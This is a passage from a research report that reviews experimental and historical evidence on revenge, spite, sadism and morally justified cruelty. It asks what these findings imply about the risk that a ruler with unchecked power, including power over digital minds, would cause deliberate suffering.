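McCullough (2015), in *What Does Revenge Want?*, puts more weight on deterrence. He argues that people seek revenge to get the offender to admit the wrong and not repeat it, and that the desire goes away once this happens. This account seems incomplete, because it doesn't easily explain the hidden punishments in Zurich, from which no trustee could have learned anything. The desire may still be strongest in people who feel vulnerable. If so, a ruler whom nobody could cheat or attack would feel less of it towards new offenders, though perhaps no less towards old enemies.

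### What ends the wish

People who want retribution usually want a certain amount of it. The students at Princeton gave an embezzler months in jail, not decades, and players of public goods games punished small shortfalls less than large ones. If a ruler's wish for revenge works the same way, the ruler will at some point think the offender has suffered enough.

Victims' satisfaction may depend less on how much the offender suffers than on how he understands the suffering. *What makes revenge satisfactory* (Gollwitzer and Denzler, 2009) set out two hypotheses. Victims might be satisfied to see the offender suffer for any reason, including bad luck, or only if he understands the suffering as a response to what he did. *What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?* (Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt, 2011) tested both in three experiments and found weak support for the first and much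 stronger support for the second. A summary of later research published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that victims were more satisfied by a message showing that the offender had changed morally than by one that restored their sense of power.

Other experiments suggest that taking revenge can make people feel worse. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008), students played a public goods game in which a simulated player urged everyone to cooperate and then stopped contributing. She earned $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51. Fifteen students could pay to reduce her earnings, and 14 did. Another 15 did not know of this option, and a third group of 15 imagined having it. On a 7-point mood scale, the punishers averaged 3.52, lower than both the 4.79 of the students without the option and the 4.53 that the third group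 expected to feel after punishing. Ten minutes later, the punishers were also thinking about the free rider more than the students without the option were (4.33 against 2.67).

With 15 people in each group, this is thin evidence for a general law. The happier students had neither punished anyone nor heard that they could, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of punishing from the effect of knowing that punishment was possible. The free rider also never replied. *Get the Message* (Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, 2014) found that feedback from the offender affects how satisfied victims are, and that people predict their satisfaction accurately when they know whether they will get feedback. Revenge probably disappoints when the offender doesn't respond.

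A ruler could punish an offender as many times as they liked. If they felt no better afterwards and couldn't stop thinking about the offender, they might give up, or they might decide that the punishment was too mild and try again. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because the students had only one chance to punish.

A sincere apology might satisfy a ruler without much cruelty, but the more power someone has over a prisoner, the harder it is to tell whether the prisoner's apology is sincere. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recounts that during the Great Purge, Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to imaginary treason, and then executed them. Those confessions had political uses, but nobody could have taken them for remorse. A ruler who wants real repentance and suspects every prisoner of faking it has a reason to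 keep punishing them.

### A ruler with no court above them

In a legal system, someone other than the victim decides the punishment, which probably makes it milder. Crockett and colleagues found that people spent less on hidden punishment when the trustee had cheated someone else than when he had cheated them. A ruler above the law can be victim, judge and lawmaker in the same case.

Even so, ordinary retribution would fall far short of an s-risk. If a million enemies were each tormented for fifty years, they would suffer for 50 million years in total, while humanity lives through about eight billion years of experience every year. To approach that scale, retribution would have to exceed the usual limits on whom it targets, how severe it is and how long it lasts.

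The usual targets are people who have done something wrong, but the ruler decides what counts as wrong. Beaten opponents are the obvious targets, and a ruler might add their families or everyone who failed to help. Ideology can widen the group much further. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the examples of Stalin, who executed Trotskyists, and ISIS, which murdered other Muslims for insufficient piety. Both groups of victims shared most of their killers' beliefs. A ruler who considers all these people guilty can punish them without noticing that this breaks the rule against punishing the innocent.

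The belief that punishment should fit the offence limits severity only if the ruler judges offences in proportion. In the second Princeton study, moral outrage was one of the main predictors of the sentence, and a ruler may feel more outrage at an insult than most people feel at a murder. Costs and rules also limit punishment. When punishment was free in the brain-scanning experiment, 11 of the 14 men chose the maximum. The experimenters had set that maximum, so nobody knows how much further the men would have gone.

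Where the law allowed it, courts have made torture part of executions, as in the burning of heretics. They also used it for the instrumental purpose of obtaining a confession or names, which is what "judicial torture" means in the strict sense. Buhler notes that public torture by elaborate methods was common in ancient Rome and medieval Europe. In 1757 Robert-François Damiens stabbed Louis XV of France with a small knife, and the king soon recovered. The court had the executioner tear Damiens's flesh with pincers, pour molten lead into the wounds and have horses pull him apart.

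Deterrence explains part of this, because a crowd was watching. When French judges sentenced a prisoner to be broken on the wheel, they sometimes added a secret clause ordering the executioner to strangle him early. Those judges wanted the public to see a terrible death but were willing to spare the prisoner most of the suffering. The judges who sentenced Damiens did not spare him. They may have thought that only such a spectacle would protect the king, or that Damiens deserved all of the suffering, and they may not have distinguished between the two.

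Even torture meant to extract information may be partly motivated by retribution. An article in Nieman Watchdog looks to the psychology of punishment to explain why many Americans supported "enhanced interrogation" when experts agreed that it produced no useful intelligence.

Death has always limited how long punishment can last. Damiens died within hours, and a prisoner whose jailers keep him alive survives a few decades at most. The avenger also grows old, and the successor may not care. Making punishment proportionate to the crime would not keep it short if the crime were large enough. At twenty years for each victim, a person responsible for a million deaths would deserve twenty million years, and people who believe in hell already accept punishment without end. If digital minds can suffer, a ruler could make a digital copy of the offender serve the whole sentence, provided the ruler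 regarded the copy as guilty of the original's crimes.

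## Spite and sadism

People who want retribution need somebody to blame, but people also harm strangers who have done nothing to them. In laboratory games, many will pay to do it. Several motives can produce this behaviour, and not all of them involve wanting the victim to suffer.

### Rivalry, spite and sadism

Suppose a man secretly sinks his neighbour's boat. He may want to own the best boat on the lake, in which case buying a better one would have worked just as well. He may want his neighbour's plans to fail, in which case he will be content even if the neighbour doesn't mind losing the boat. Or he may want his neighbour to be miserable, in which case he will be disappointed if the neighbour doesn't mind.

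Rivalry is wanting to be ahead of someone. Spite is a willingness to accept a loss in order to make someone else worse off, with no material gain. Sadism is enjoying or valuing another's suffering for its own sake, whether or not the victim deserves it. The weight model treats the three alike because in each, another person's loss counts as a gain, but they would lead a ruler to do different things. A rivalrous ruler of the world would already be ahead of everyone. A spiteful ruler could ruin an enemy's plans without causing much pain, while a sadistic one would need victims who are alive and suffering.

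Sadism also requires victims that can feel. Buhler's companion essay, *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, notes that a spiteful person might target something that has preferences but no feelings, which is how some people see chatbots, while a sadist would have no reason to. So a sadistic ruler who doubted that digital minds were conscious would have less interest in tormenting them, however cheap they were.

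Buhler uses "sadism" more widely, to mean any intrinsic preference for more suffering, even if the person has it only in certain circumstances and takes no pleasure in the suffering. By this definition, a woman who grimly wants her brother's killer to suffer because he deserves it is a sadist, whereas this report counts her as wanting retribution. Buhler also writes that almost all humans show weak forms of sadism, which is much easier to believe if the word includes a wish for deserved punishment.

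### Paying to destroy other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four to gamble for ten rounds. Two players in each group got larger stakes and then a gift because their surnames came first in the alphabet. This left them with about £11 each and the others with about £6. Everyone could then anonymously destroy other players' money, paying between 2 and 25 pence for each pound destroyed.

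Most players (62.5%) paid to burn other players' money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. A higher price did not reduce the number of people who burned money. At 25 pence, they burned about 44% less but still spent nearly 15% of their own earnings on it.

Much of this money burning was about fairness. Richer players lost more, and the unlucky players burned undeserved gifts much more than gambling winnings. The lucky players expected this, and one explained afterwards that the others were bound to burn a winner's money, so it made sense to burn theirs first. *Fear the evil eye* describes a variant of the game that removed this reason for striking first by carrying out the decisions of only one randomly chosen player. Almost half the players still burned money, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings.

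*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) describes a game in which players had no unfairness to correct. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's income, at no cost or benefit to themselves. In the open version, the partner could see what they had done. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed some of the money, so the partner usually couldn't tell whether the student or chance was responsible. Students with low earnings were no more destructive than the rest, which counts against envy as the motive.

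Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, ran a similar game for a single round and charged for the destruction, at one unit for every five destroyed. Players in both games did more damage when they could hide it:

| | Open | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink and Sadrieh: several rounds, free | 8.5% of decisions | 39.4% of decisions |
| Abbink and Herrmann: one round, at a cost | 10% of players | 25.8% of players |

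Fear of retaliation could explain the difference in the longer game, but not in a one-round game, where nobody can retaliate. So shame probably holds people back as well.

Still, people who destroy money in secret may do it because they expect the same from their partner, rather than from a taste for harm. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of these games, reports that 56.3% of the people who destroyed money in the hidden single-round game expected their partner to do the same. The best test is a game in which only one player can do any damage. That player is the closest laboratory equivalent of a ruler whom nobody can threaten. In one such experiment nobody did any damage, and in another only 4% did, although between half and four-fifths of players attacked when both sides could. Two further experiments found rates of 11% and 15.5%.

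Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*. They found that people destroyed money in about 30% of their opportunities, and destroyed about 20% of the money they could have. They found no sign that journals prefer studies with nastier results. People did about 15% less damage when other participants could see it, but the evidence for this was weak, and being visible only to the victim made no clear difference. Hiding may therefore matter less than the Tilburg result suggests.

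Quite small changes to the situation have large effects. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which 22% of players were destructive in the ordinary game and none were if they had hugged beforehand. Giving players something else to do also reduced the damage, so some of it may come from boredom. In experiments with over 10,000 people, the rate of destructive choices rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the decision to an individual. Herders in southern Namibia were more destructive if they came from areas with poor grazing (40% against 23%). Because the results vary this much with people's circumstances, the games probably don't measure a fixed amount of malice in each person.

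### Punishing people for being generous

In public goods games, some players pay to punish the people who contribute most, instead of the free riders.

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran such a game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds together, and each player received 20 tokens per round. After seeing what the others had contributed, players could anonymously spend a token to deduct three from any of them. The researchers called punishment antisocial when the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

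Players punished free riders similarly everywhere, but how much they punished generous players varied widely. Students in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham hardly ever did so, while this antisocial punishment was common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, players punished generous people as harshly as free riders. Antisocial punishment eliminated the benefits of punishment. Average contributions in Boston were 9.3 tokens without the option to punish and 18 with it, compared with 6.4 and 5.7 in Athens.

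Revenge is the most likely explanation in most of the cities. Players who had just lost tokens to punishment were then more likely to punish high contributors, whom they could reasonably suspect of having punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players wanted to dominate the others or come out ahead of them, and that some resented do-gooders for making them look bad. Few of these motives involve wanting anyone to suffer, but they show that decent behaviour is poor protection against hostility, and that people can feel wronged by someone who only enforced a reasonable rule.

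Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and more tolerance of things like tax evasion and fare dodging. This correlation doesn't show that people become nastier once they are above the law, because the students in Athens were no more above the law than those in Boston, and 16 cities can differ in many ways that nobody measured.

### Everyday sadism

Researchers can't use these economic games to tell sadism from spite, because players can only take money. Psychologists have tried to study sadism directly by asking people whether they enjoy hurting others and then giving them a chance to do it.

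Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, offered 71 psychology students a choice of unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping someone else kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs received three live pill bugs, in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and a converted coffee grinder that made a crunching noise. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades. Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill bugs. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a sadism questionnaire was associated with roughly double the odds of that choice, after adjusting for other dark traits, gender and fear of bugs. Among students with high sadism scores, those who chose to kill bugs reported more pleasure than those who chose another job.

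Another 71 students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent. Before each trial, the players chose how loud a noise the loser would hear, and the opponent always chose silence. Some students could blast the opponent as soon as they won. The others first had to count letters in a page of nonsense text, a task dull enough that only someone keen to hurt the opponent would bother.

When blasting took no work, students who scored high on sadism chose stronger blasts (a correlation of 0.57), but so did those who scored high on psychopathy (0.62). When it required work, the correlations were 0.40 for sadism and 0.22 for psychopathy. Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists will work to hurt an innocent person.

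That is more than the data can support. Only 39 students were in the group that had to work, too few to easily tell a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.22. After adjustment for the other dark traits, the result for sadism had a *p*-value of 0.08, so if there were no real link, chance would produce a result at least as strong about one time in twelve. The questionnaire had a reliability of 0.61 in this study, where 1 would mean that its questions all measured the same thing. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The bug result is fragile too, since it loses statistical significance without the adjustments for gender and fear of bugs.

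Later studies used much larger samples. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 people in total. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive whether or not the target had provoked them, even after controlling for impulsivity, general aggressiveness and other dark traits. They also felt better while being aggressive, but only to the extent that they thought the target was suffering. This finding is the most useful for telling the motives apart, because someone who only wanted to win would not need the loser to be in pain.

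The good mood didn't last, and afterwards the sadists felt worse. Chester compares them to drinkers who treat a hangover with more alcohol, and suggests that they might look for another victim. If that is right, sadism lacks the natural stopping point that retribution usually has. But these studies did not follow anyone for long enough to show whether feeling bad after one act of aggression leads to a lifetime of escalating cruelty.

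### What the questionnaires measure

Buhler warns that much behaviour only looks sadistic. People who enjoy bullfights may want to see the bull suffer, or they may enjoy the spectacle and feel nothing for the bull. He makes the same point about some statements on sadism questionnaires. Someone who agrees that "Watching a fist-fight excites me" may just like excitement, and "I have humiliated others to keep them in line" describes a way of getting obedience. The second statement comes from the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, which the bug experiment used.

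He thinks other statements are better evidence, and some clearly are, such as "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment." But his list also includes "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people", which fits retribution at least as well if sadism has the narrower meaning. A person might also agree that they would enjoy hurting someone sexually while thinking only of a consenting partner.

*Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* provides some evidence that this is a practical problem. The researchers asked people how they would feel about stories in which someone suffers emotional harm, and whether they would do something similar. Scores on a common scale of everyday sadism correlated at 0.37 with willingness to do harm but only 0.13 with pleasure at the harm. A narrower scale of "affective sadism" predicted the pleasure, and once the researchers controlled for it, the everyday scale no longer predicted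 pleasure. So the everyday scale may be better at finding people who are prepared to hurt others than at finding people who want others to suffer.

No questionnaire of this kind measures what a person would give up to see someone suffer, or how severe they would want the suffering to be. We would need to know both about a ruler. Anyone seeking power also has good reason to lie in their answers.

The most convincing evidence that sadism exists comes from outside the laboratory. Buhler cites murderers who kidnapped strangers, tortured them in secret and kept inventing new methods. The victims had no information to give and there was nobody else to intimidate, so it is hard to think of a motive other than making them suffer. He also mentions people who send flashing images to strangers with epilepsy, hoping to cause seizures. These cases show that the motive is real, but not how common it is.

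### Where sadism might come from

A desire for revenge may have evolved because it deters people from wronging you, but this doesn't explain cruelty to people who have done nothing to you. Buhler lists several other hypotheses and stresses that more than one could be true.

One hypothesis for why sadism evolved is that wanting enemies to suffer helped groups frighten and defeat them. Another is that wanting others to suffer helped individuals dominate people close to them, and so survive and have more children. Both are plausible, since cruelty can intimidate. But a calculating person could use cruelty to frighten rivals without enjoying it, so the hypotheses also need to explain why the enjoyment helped. Perhaps, like spite, it made threats more believable.

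The money games fit these two hypotheses badly. Players destroyed more money when the damage looked like bad luck, even though such damage can't make anyone feared or respected. This isn't decisive, because an evolved desire can persist where it is useless, as the desire for revenge does. Buhler explains people who torture strangers in secret the same way, as acting on a desire that once brought advantages in conflict but brings none there. But this explanation is hard to test, because it fits both public and secret cruelty.

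The psychologist Victor Nell argued in 2006 that sadism helped people to hunt. Enjoying the chase and not minding the sight of blood would clearly help a hunter, but it is less clear why enjoying the animal's suffering would, since a hunter is better off if the prey dies quickly. Buhler doubts that a cat playing with a bird cares whether the bird suffers. If early hunters were like the cat, hunting would explain why people enjoy violence, but something else would have to explain how that developed into enjoying others' pain.

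Sadism may also depend on upbringing. Buhler cites studies in which children who tortured animals were more likely to be victims of abuse, and one in which people who played a lot of violent video games later scored higher on everyday sadism. These are correlations, and an unusually cruel child might seek out violent games. None of the explanations for sadism has much direct support, so we can't use them to predict how strong the wish to hurt others would be in someone with unlimited power.

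### From a few coins to a ruler

The experiments show that a minority of ordinary people will harm a stranger for no gain, even when they have nothing to fear. They don't show how far those people would go. The most a student in Tilburg could cost someone in one round was 80 cents, and a person can find that funny and still be horrified by torture. The 11% and 15.5% are therefore not estimates of the share of rulers who would torment people for fun.

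A small study can easily miss the people who matter most. If one person in a thousand would torture strangers for pleasure, a sample of 71 students would have about a 7% chance of including one, and no ethical experiment would give that student the opportunity. The absence of extreme cruelty in laboratory studies therefore doesn't show that such people don't exist, and one of them could come to rule the world.

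A secure ruler would also be in a situation that no experiment has reproduced, with nobody to fear or answer to. Players were less destructive when they had nobody to fear, but a lack of accountability probably made them more destructive. Distance from the victims might matter too, since a ruler may have little in common with other people and even less with digital minds. According to *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, people are less aggressive towards someone who shares their first name or birthday, and in another bug-killing experiment, participants who felt more similar to the bugs killed fewer of them.

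The scale of the suffering a sadistic ruler caused would depend heavily on the type of sadism. A ruler who tortured people for the pleasure of watching, at one victim an hour for sixteen hours a day, would torture fewer than 300,000 people in fifty years. This would be a horrifying crime, but far too small to be an s-risk. To reach that scale, the ruler would have to enjoy merely knowing about suffering, and enjoy it more the more there was, or else value suffering for its own sake, even if it brought no pleasure. The laboratory studies measure pleasure at the suffering of one person at a time, so they provide almost no evidence about either motive.

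### Would less sadism mean fewer s-risks?

*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler, 2024) gives several reasons to doubt the seemingly obvious claim that a world with less sadism would have a lower risk of astronomical suffering. The paper may no longer reflect Buhler's views.

Sadism may go together with traits that make people bad at keeping control of the future. If so, reducing it could leave more agents able to spread through space and hold on to power. This would increase the potential for conflict, which can cause vast suffering even without sadists. Reducing sadism could also have unforeseen bad effects. Buhler thinks it very unlikely by default that anyone would create astronomical suffering out of sadism, so the attempt to prevent it might backfire if publicising the possibility gave the idea to someone who would act on it.

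He would also be wary of getting rid of spite along with sadism, because some spite could help protect against bullies.

Buhler's worry about conflict concerns the total risk from all causes, including how many powerful agents there are. It doesn't change the comparison between a human who has already taken over and an AI that has. All else equal, a less sadistic ruler will cause less deliberate suffering. But an attempt to reduce sadism would change other things too, and someone who wants to reduce s-risks has to consider those changes.

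## Cruelty that its perpetrators think is right

A ruler can make people suffer on purpose without enjoying it. Psychologists explain in three main ways how people who don't enjoy cruelty come to do terrible things. They may believe the violence is right, they may find ways not to feel guilty about it, or they may stop seeing the victims as human. Believing that the victims ought to suffer gives someone a reason to want suffering, whereas avoiding guilt or seeing the victims as less than human only removes a reason to hold back.

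### Violence meant to put things right

In *Virtuous Violence*, Fiske and Rai (2014) argue that most violence is morally motivated. They say people usually hurt others to create, protect, repair or end a relationship, and feel entitled or obliged to do so. By "morally motivated" they mean that the perpetrator thinks the violence is right, whether or not it is justified.

Fiske and Rai's theory has four moral motives: unity, hierarchy, equality and proportionality. Brothers who kill their sister to cleanse the family of dishonour act for unity. An authority that tortures traitors is defending a hierarchy, and a man who avenges his wife's murder acts for equality, because he wants to get even. Fiske and Rai put the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki under proportionality, because it rested on a calculation about how to reduce American casualties.

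If that kind of calculation counts as a moral motive, few wars fall outside the theory. The claim that *most* violence is morally motivated is also hard to test, because much of the evidence is what perpetrators say about themselves, and they have an obvious reason to present themselves as righteous. Steven Pinker, in the foreword to *Virtuous Violence*, says his own study of ten thousand years of violence led him to a very similar conclusion. The argument about rulers depends only on the weaker claim that some people do terrible things because they think them right, which is hard to doubt.

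Moral violence doesn't always aim at suffering. Ethnic cleansers want to get rid of people they think pollute the nation, and a painless death or expulsion would serve that purpose. But Collins, in a 1974 article that Fiske and Rai quote, wrote of torture that "The cruelty is not incidental; it is the main purpose". He thought that authorities tortured people to enforce submission, and gouged out eyes or cut off limbs to humiliate them. A ruler who only wants submission can stop once the victim submits, but one who thinks a traitor deserves humiliation may continue.

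### Eight ways to quiet a conscience

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, treats morality mainly as a restraint. Most people avoid cruelty because they know they would condemn themselves for it. They can still do terrible things, without changing their moral standards, if they prevent this self-censure from starting. Bandura describes eight ways of doing so:

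| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | A soldier who was brought up not to kill comes to see killing as defending his country. |
| Euphemism | Armies call the civilians they kill "collateral damage". |
| Flattering comparison | Defenders of the Vietnam War set its destruction against enslavement by Communists. |
| Displacing responsibility | Nazi camp commandants claimed that they had only followed orders. |
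| Diffusing responsibility | A prison guard strapped down the legs of condemned men and said he wasn't the executioner. |
| Ignoring the consequences | An arms dealer who supplied despots avoided finding out what they did with the weapons. |
| Dehumanization | Greek torturers called their victims "worms". |
| Blaming the victim | One side in a feud picks out an act of self-defence by the other and calls it the provocation. |

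The change is usually gradual. One prison guard who took part in 126 executions thought about them at first when he got home, but in the end "it was just another job".

Bandura's theory is closest to Fiske and Rai's in its account of moral justification, but the two differ on whether the moral belief comes first. In Bandura's theory, people already have some other reason to do harm, such as money, orders or fear, and the justification lets them go ahead. Fiske and Rai think the moral belief is often the reason. A perpetrator might justify the harm in the same words in either case, but someone who only needed an excuse would stop once the money or the orders stopped. Bandura does accept that a high moral purpose can let people take pride in the harm as well as remove their guilt, and that blaming victims can create a wish to punish them. His other mechanisms mostly make harm easier to ignore,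 and a person who avoids finding out about suffering can hardly be causing harm for the sake of that suffering.

### Milgram's volunteers

Part of Bandura's evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram's volunteers asked a man in another room questions and gave him what seemed to be electric shocks, increasing the voltage after every mistake. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Whenever a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told them to go on. In the standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

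Bandura argues that the volunteers obeyed because the experimenter took responsibility, so they didn't feel they were to blame. He complains that people rarely mention how many refused once the suffering was hard to ignore. Obedience fell from 65% when the victim was out of sight to 40% when he was in the same room, and to 30% when volunteers had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate.

The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher think the volunteers believed in the cause they were helping. In their reading, people continued if they identified with the experimenter and his science, and stopped if they identified with the victim. The results of Milgram's other versions of the experiment fit this. Obedience was 92.5% when a colleague gave the shocks and the volunteer had a secondary task, but 10% when two colleagues refused to go on. It was about 20% when an ordinary man gave the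 instructions, and zero when two experimenters disagreed with each other.

Those figures also fit obedience to a legitimate authority. People's responses to different instructions are better evidence for Haslam and Reicher's view. Milgram's experimenters had four set phrases for urging people to continue, and only the last, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was plainly an order. When Jerry Burger repeated the study in 2009, everyone who heard that phrase refused. But experimenters used it only on people who had already resisted the three milder phrases. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem in 2014 by giving different people different phrases, in a harmless task that involved choosing insulting words for increasingly likeable groups. People were more likely to continue when the phrase appealed to science, and less likely when it sounded like an order.

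If they are right, a cruel leader gets more from followers who share the cause than from those who merely obey. Bandura would agree, since he points out that officials who disowned all responsibility would work only when told to. But Milgram's volunteers wanted the study to succeed without wanting the man they thought they were shocking to suffer, and most would presumably have been relieved to learn that he felt nothing.

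### Harm for money and harm as punishment

If dehumanization works by removing sympathy, it should make people readier to hurt someone for gain but not readier to punish them, because there is little point in punishing someone who can't deserve it, feel it or understand it. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) tested this prediction in five online experiments with Americans. It defined dehumanization narrowly, as failing to recognise that someone has a mind that can plan, feel pain, love and hate.

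The first experiment was a survey of 187 people. Some rated their approval of sweatshop goods and animal experiments, and the rest rated their approval of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. The less mind people saw in the workers and animals, the more they approved of using them (a correlation of −0.39). Approval of killing murderers and soldiers was unrelated to how much mind people saw in them (−0.01). Another survey asked 101 people about drone strikes. Those who saw less mind in Iraqi civilians were more willing to accept strikes that killed them (−0.34), but the link was not significant for ISIS terrorists (0.11).

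In the third experiment, 363 people imagined they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read that he was John, a 29-year-old with brown hair who was ambitious and imaginative but high-strung and insecure. Others read only that he was a man. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to break his thumb for money averaged 3.90 for John and 4.64 for the anonymous man. Willingness to break it as a punishment averaged 4.13 for John and 4.04 for the anonymous man.

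The last two experiments, with about 350 people in each, reversed the question by asking whether imagining harm changes how people see the victim. Some participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or to punish him for being evil and enjoying other people's suffering. The others read about the same strangers without imagining any harm. In one experiment the stranger was awake and in the other he was asleep. Everyone then rated his mind on a scale from 1 to 5:

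| | Ordinary stranger, harmed for money | Evil stranger, harmed as punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, no harm imagined | 4.46 | 3.78 |
| Awake, harm imagined | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Asleep, no harm imagined | 2.85 | 2.98 |
| Asleep, harm imagined | 2.99 | 3.60 |

People who imagined hurting the waking stranger for money saw less of a mind in him, while those who imagined punishing the sleeping stranger saw more of a mind in him.

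The thumb experiment is the only one that tests whether dehumanization causes violence, and its result is weaker than the article's title implies. The description had a significant effect on breaking a thumb for money but not as punishment, and the difference between the two effects was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.086). *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) later retested one of the article's significant findings with 855 people, compared with 182 originally. Judging by the sample size, it was the effect of the description on breaking a thumb for money. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the replication as successful in its entry for *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. The theory's claim about violence for gain has therefore been replicated, but its claim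 about punishment still rests on Rai and colleagues' failure to find an effect, which the 2024 project did not retest.

### Does torture presuppose a human victim?

Philosophers had already raised a similar objection to the idea that dehumanization explains atrocities. Kate Manne argued in a 2016 article that recognising people as human does less to make us treat them decently than the theory assumes (described in *Who Do We Think We Are?*, The Hedgehog Review, 2021). One of her examples is Elliot Rodger, who committed a mass shooting in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 and said he was punishing women for ignoring him and preferring other men. He was enraged because he knew that women could think, love and choose.

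The psychologist Paul Bloom and, in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over (2019) also argue that perpetrators can see their victims as human. Torturers humiliate their victims, force them to watch each other suffer and put them through show trials, none of which would make sense with a rat. Propagandists also call their targets criminals and traitors, which only people can be. Perpetrators may call someone vermin because they know the word will hurt.

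Bandura recounts a story from Primo Levi in which a Nazi camp commandant was asked why the guards went to such lengths to degrade people they were going to kill anyway. He answered that it made the work less distressing for those who ran the gas chambers. If he was telling the truth, the guards humiliated people to make them seem less human, so humiliation doesn't prove that killers see their victims as fully human when they kill them.

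Defenders of the theory also deny that dehumanization is all or nothing. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith argues that perpetrators can think of the same people as human and subhuman at once, and that this makes the victims seem monstrous to them. Ben Phillips distinguishes between seeing people as biologically less than fully human and seeing them as lacking any deep commitment to good values. A torturer could consider a prisoner subhuman in that moral sense without doubting that the prisoner feels pain. *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Paladino and Haslam, 2021) accuses Over of attacking a straw man.

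The largest body of data supports the defenders on one point, that calling people subhuman is not just a way of expressing dislike. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) combined 120 samples totalling 128,022 people. Many of the studies asked participants to place a group on a drawing of human evolution, from a stooping ancestor to an upright human. When dehumanization and dislike were analysed together, dehumanization still predicted support for violence (a standardised effect of 0.30), while dislike added almost nothing (0.04).

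Landry and colleagues then surveyed 3,773 people about real enemies. Russians and Ukrainians rated each other, for example, as did Israelis and Palestinians. Dehumanization predicted support for extreme violence in all seven samples, even after the researchers accounted for hatred, disgust and beliefs that the enemy was immoral. They also asked 1,180 people who had rated a group well below fully human whether they meant it, and 59% said they did.

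These results conflict with those of Rai and colleagues less than they seem to, because the two teams measured different things. The conflict seems especially strong because the link in the combined studies was strongest for wartime enemies and people who had broken moral rules. But someone can place terrorists near the bottom of the evolutionary drawing for being depraved and still know that they plan, hate and feel pain. In their reply to an earlier critique by Fincher and others (2018), Rai and colleagues defended their narrow definition as a strength of their research. It makes their result easier to interpret but leaves out much of what people usually mean by dehumanization.

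Studies disagree about whether dehumanization makes people want harsher punishment. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found that people who saw offenders as less human wanted harsher sentences, regardless of how outraged they were. A later study, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, reached the opposite conclusion. If perpetrators can see victims as morally subhuman but still able to suffer, dehumanization and the wish to punish can reinforce each other.

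Perpetrators may be most dangerous when they deny a victim's goodness but not the victim's capacity for pain, because they then feel no sympathy but still think the victim is worth punishing. In the drone survey, people rated ISIS terrorists much lower than Iraqi civilians for love and compassion (3.65 against 4.78 out of 5), and that difference accounted for nearly all of the gap in how human the two groups seemed.

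### What a ruler would want from the victims

Suppose a ruler with obedient AI has just put down a rebellion in one province. What happens to the rebels depends on how the ruler sees them:

| The ruler thinks of the rebels as | Likely treatment | If the ruler learned that they could feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Vermin or tools | Kill them, or work them to death | It would make no difference |
| A problem for the machines to solve out of sight | The same, without asking for details | The ruler would be relieved |
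| Traitors who must pay for what they did | Keep them alive and make them suffer | The punishment would be pointless |

In the weight model, dehumanization in Rai and colleagues' sense reduces a positive weight towards zero. Moral disengagement has much the same effect on the ruler's decisions, even if the ruler would still care when forced to face the victim's suffering. Either one makes a human ruler more like an indifferent AI. Only a moral motive makes the weight negative, so that the ruler aims to make the victim suffer.

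Moral motives matter more for deliberate suffering because machines can replace forced labourers, but not a victim whom the ruler wants to punish. Reminding the ruler that the victims are human may not help, since a ruler who wants traitors to understand what they did already sees them as people. Such a reminder can work on someone who has no quarrel with the victims, as it did at My Lai in Vietnam, where American soldiers massacred about 500 villagers in 1968. Bandura describes how Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw a woman and her children looking to him for help and landed between the villagers and the soldiers.

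A ruler who thought that programs felt nothing might neglect digital minds but would have no reason to torment them, and neither would a sadist with the same doubts. The sleeping-stranger experiment weakly suggests that wanting to punish someone makes it easier to believe that they can suffer, but an experiment about an imagined pinprick is very weak evidence about how a ruler would treat a digital copy of an enemy.

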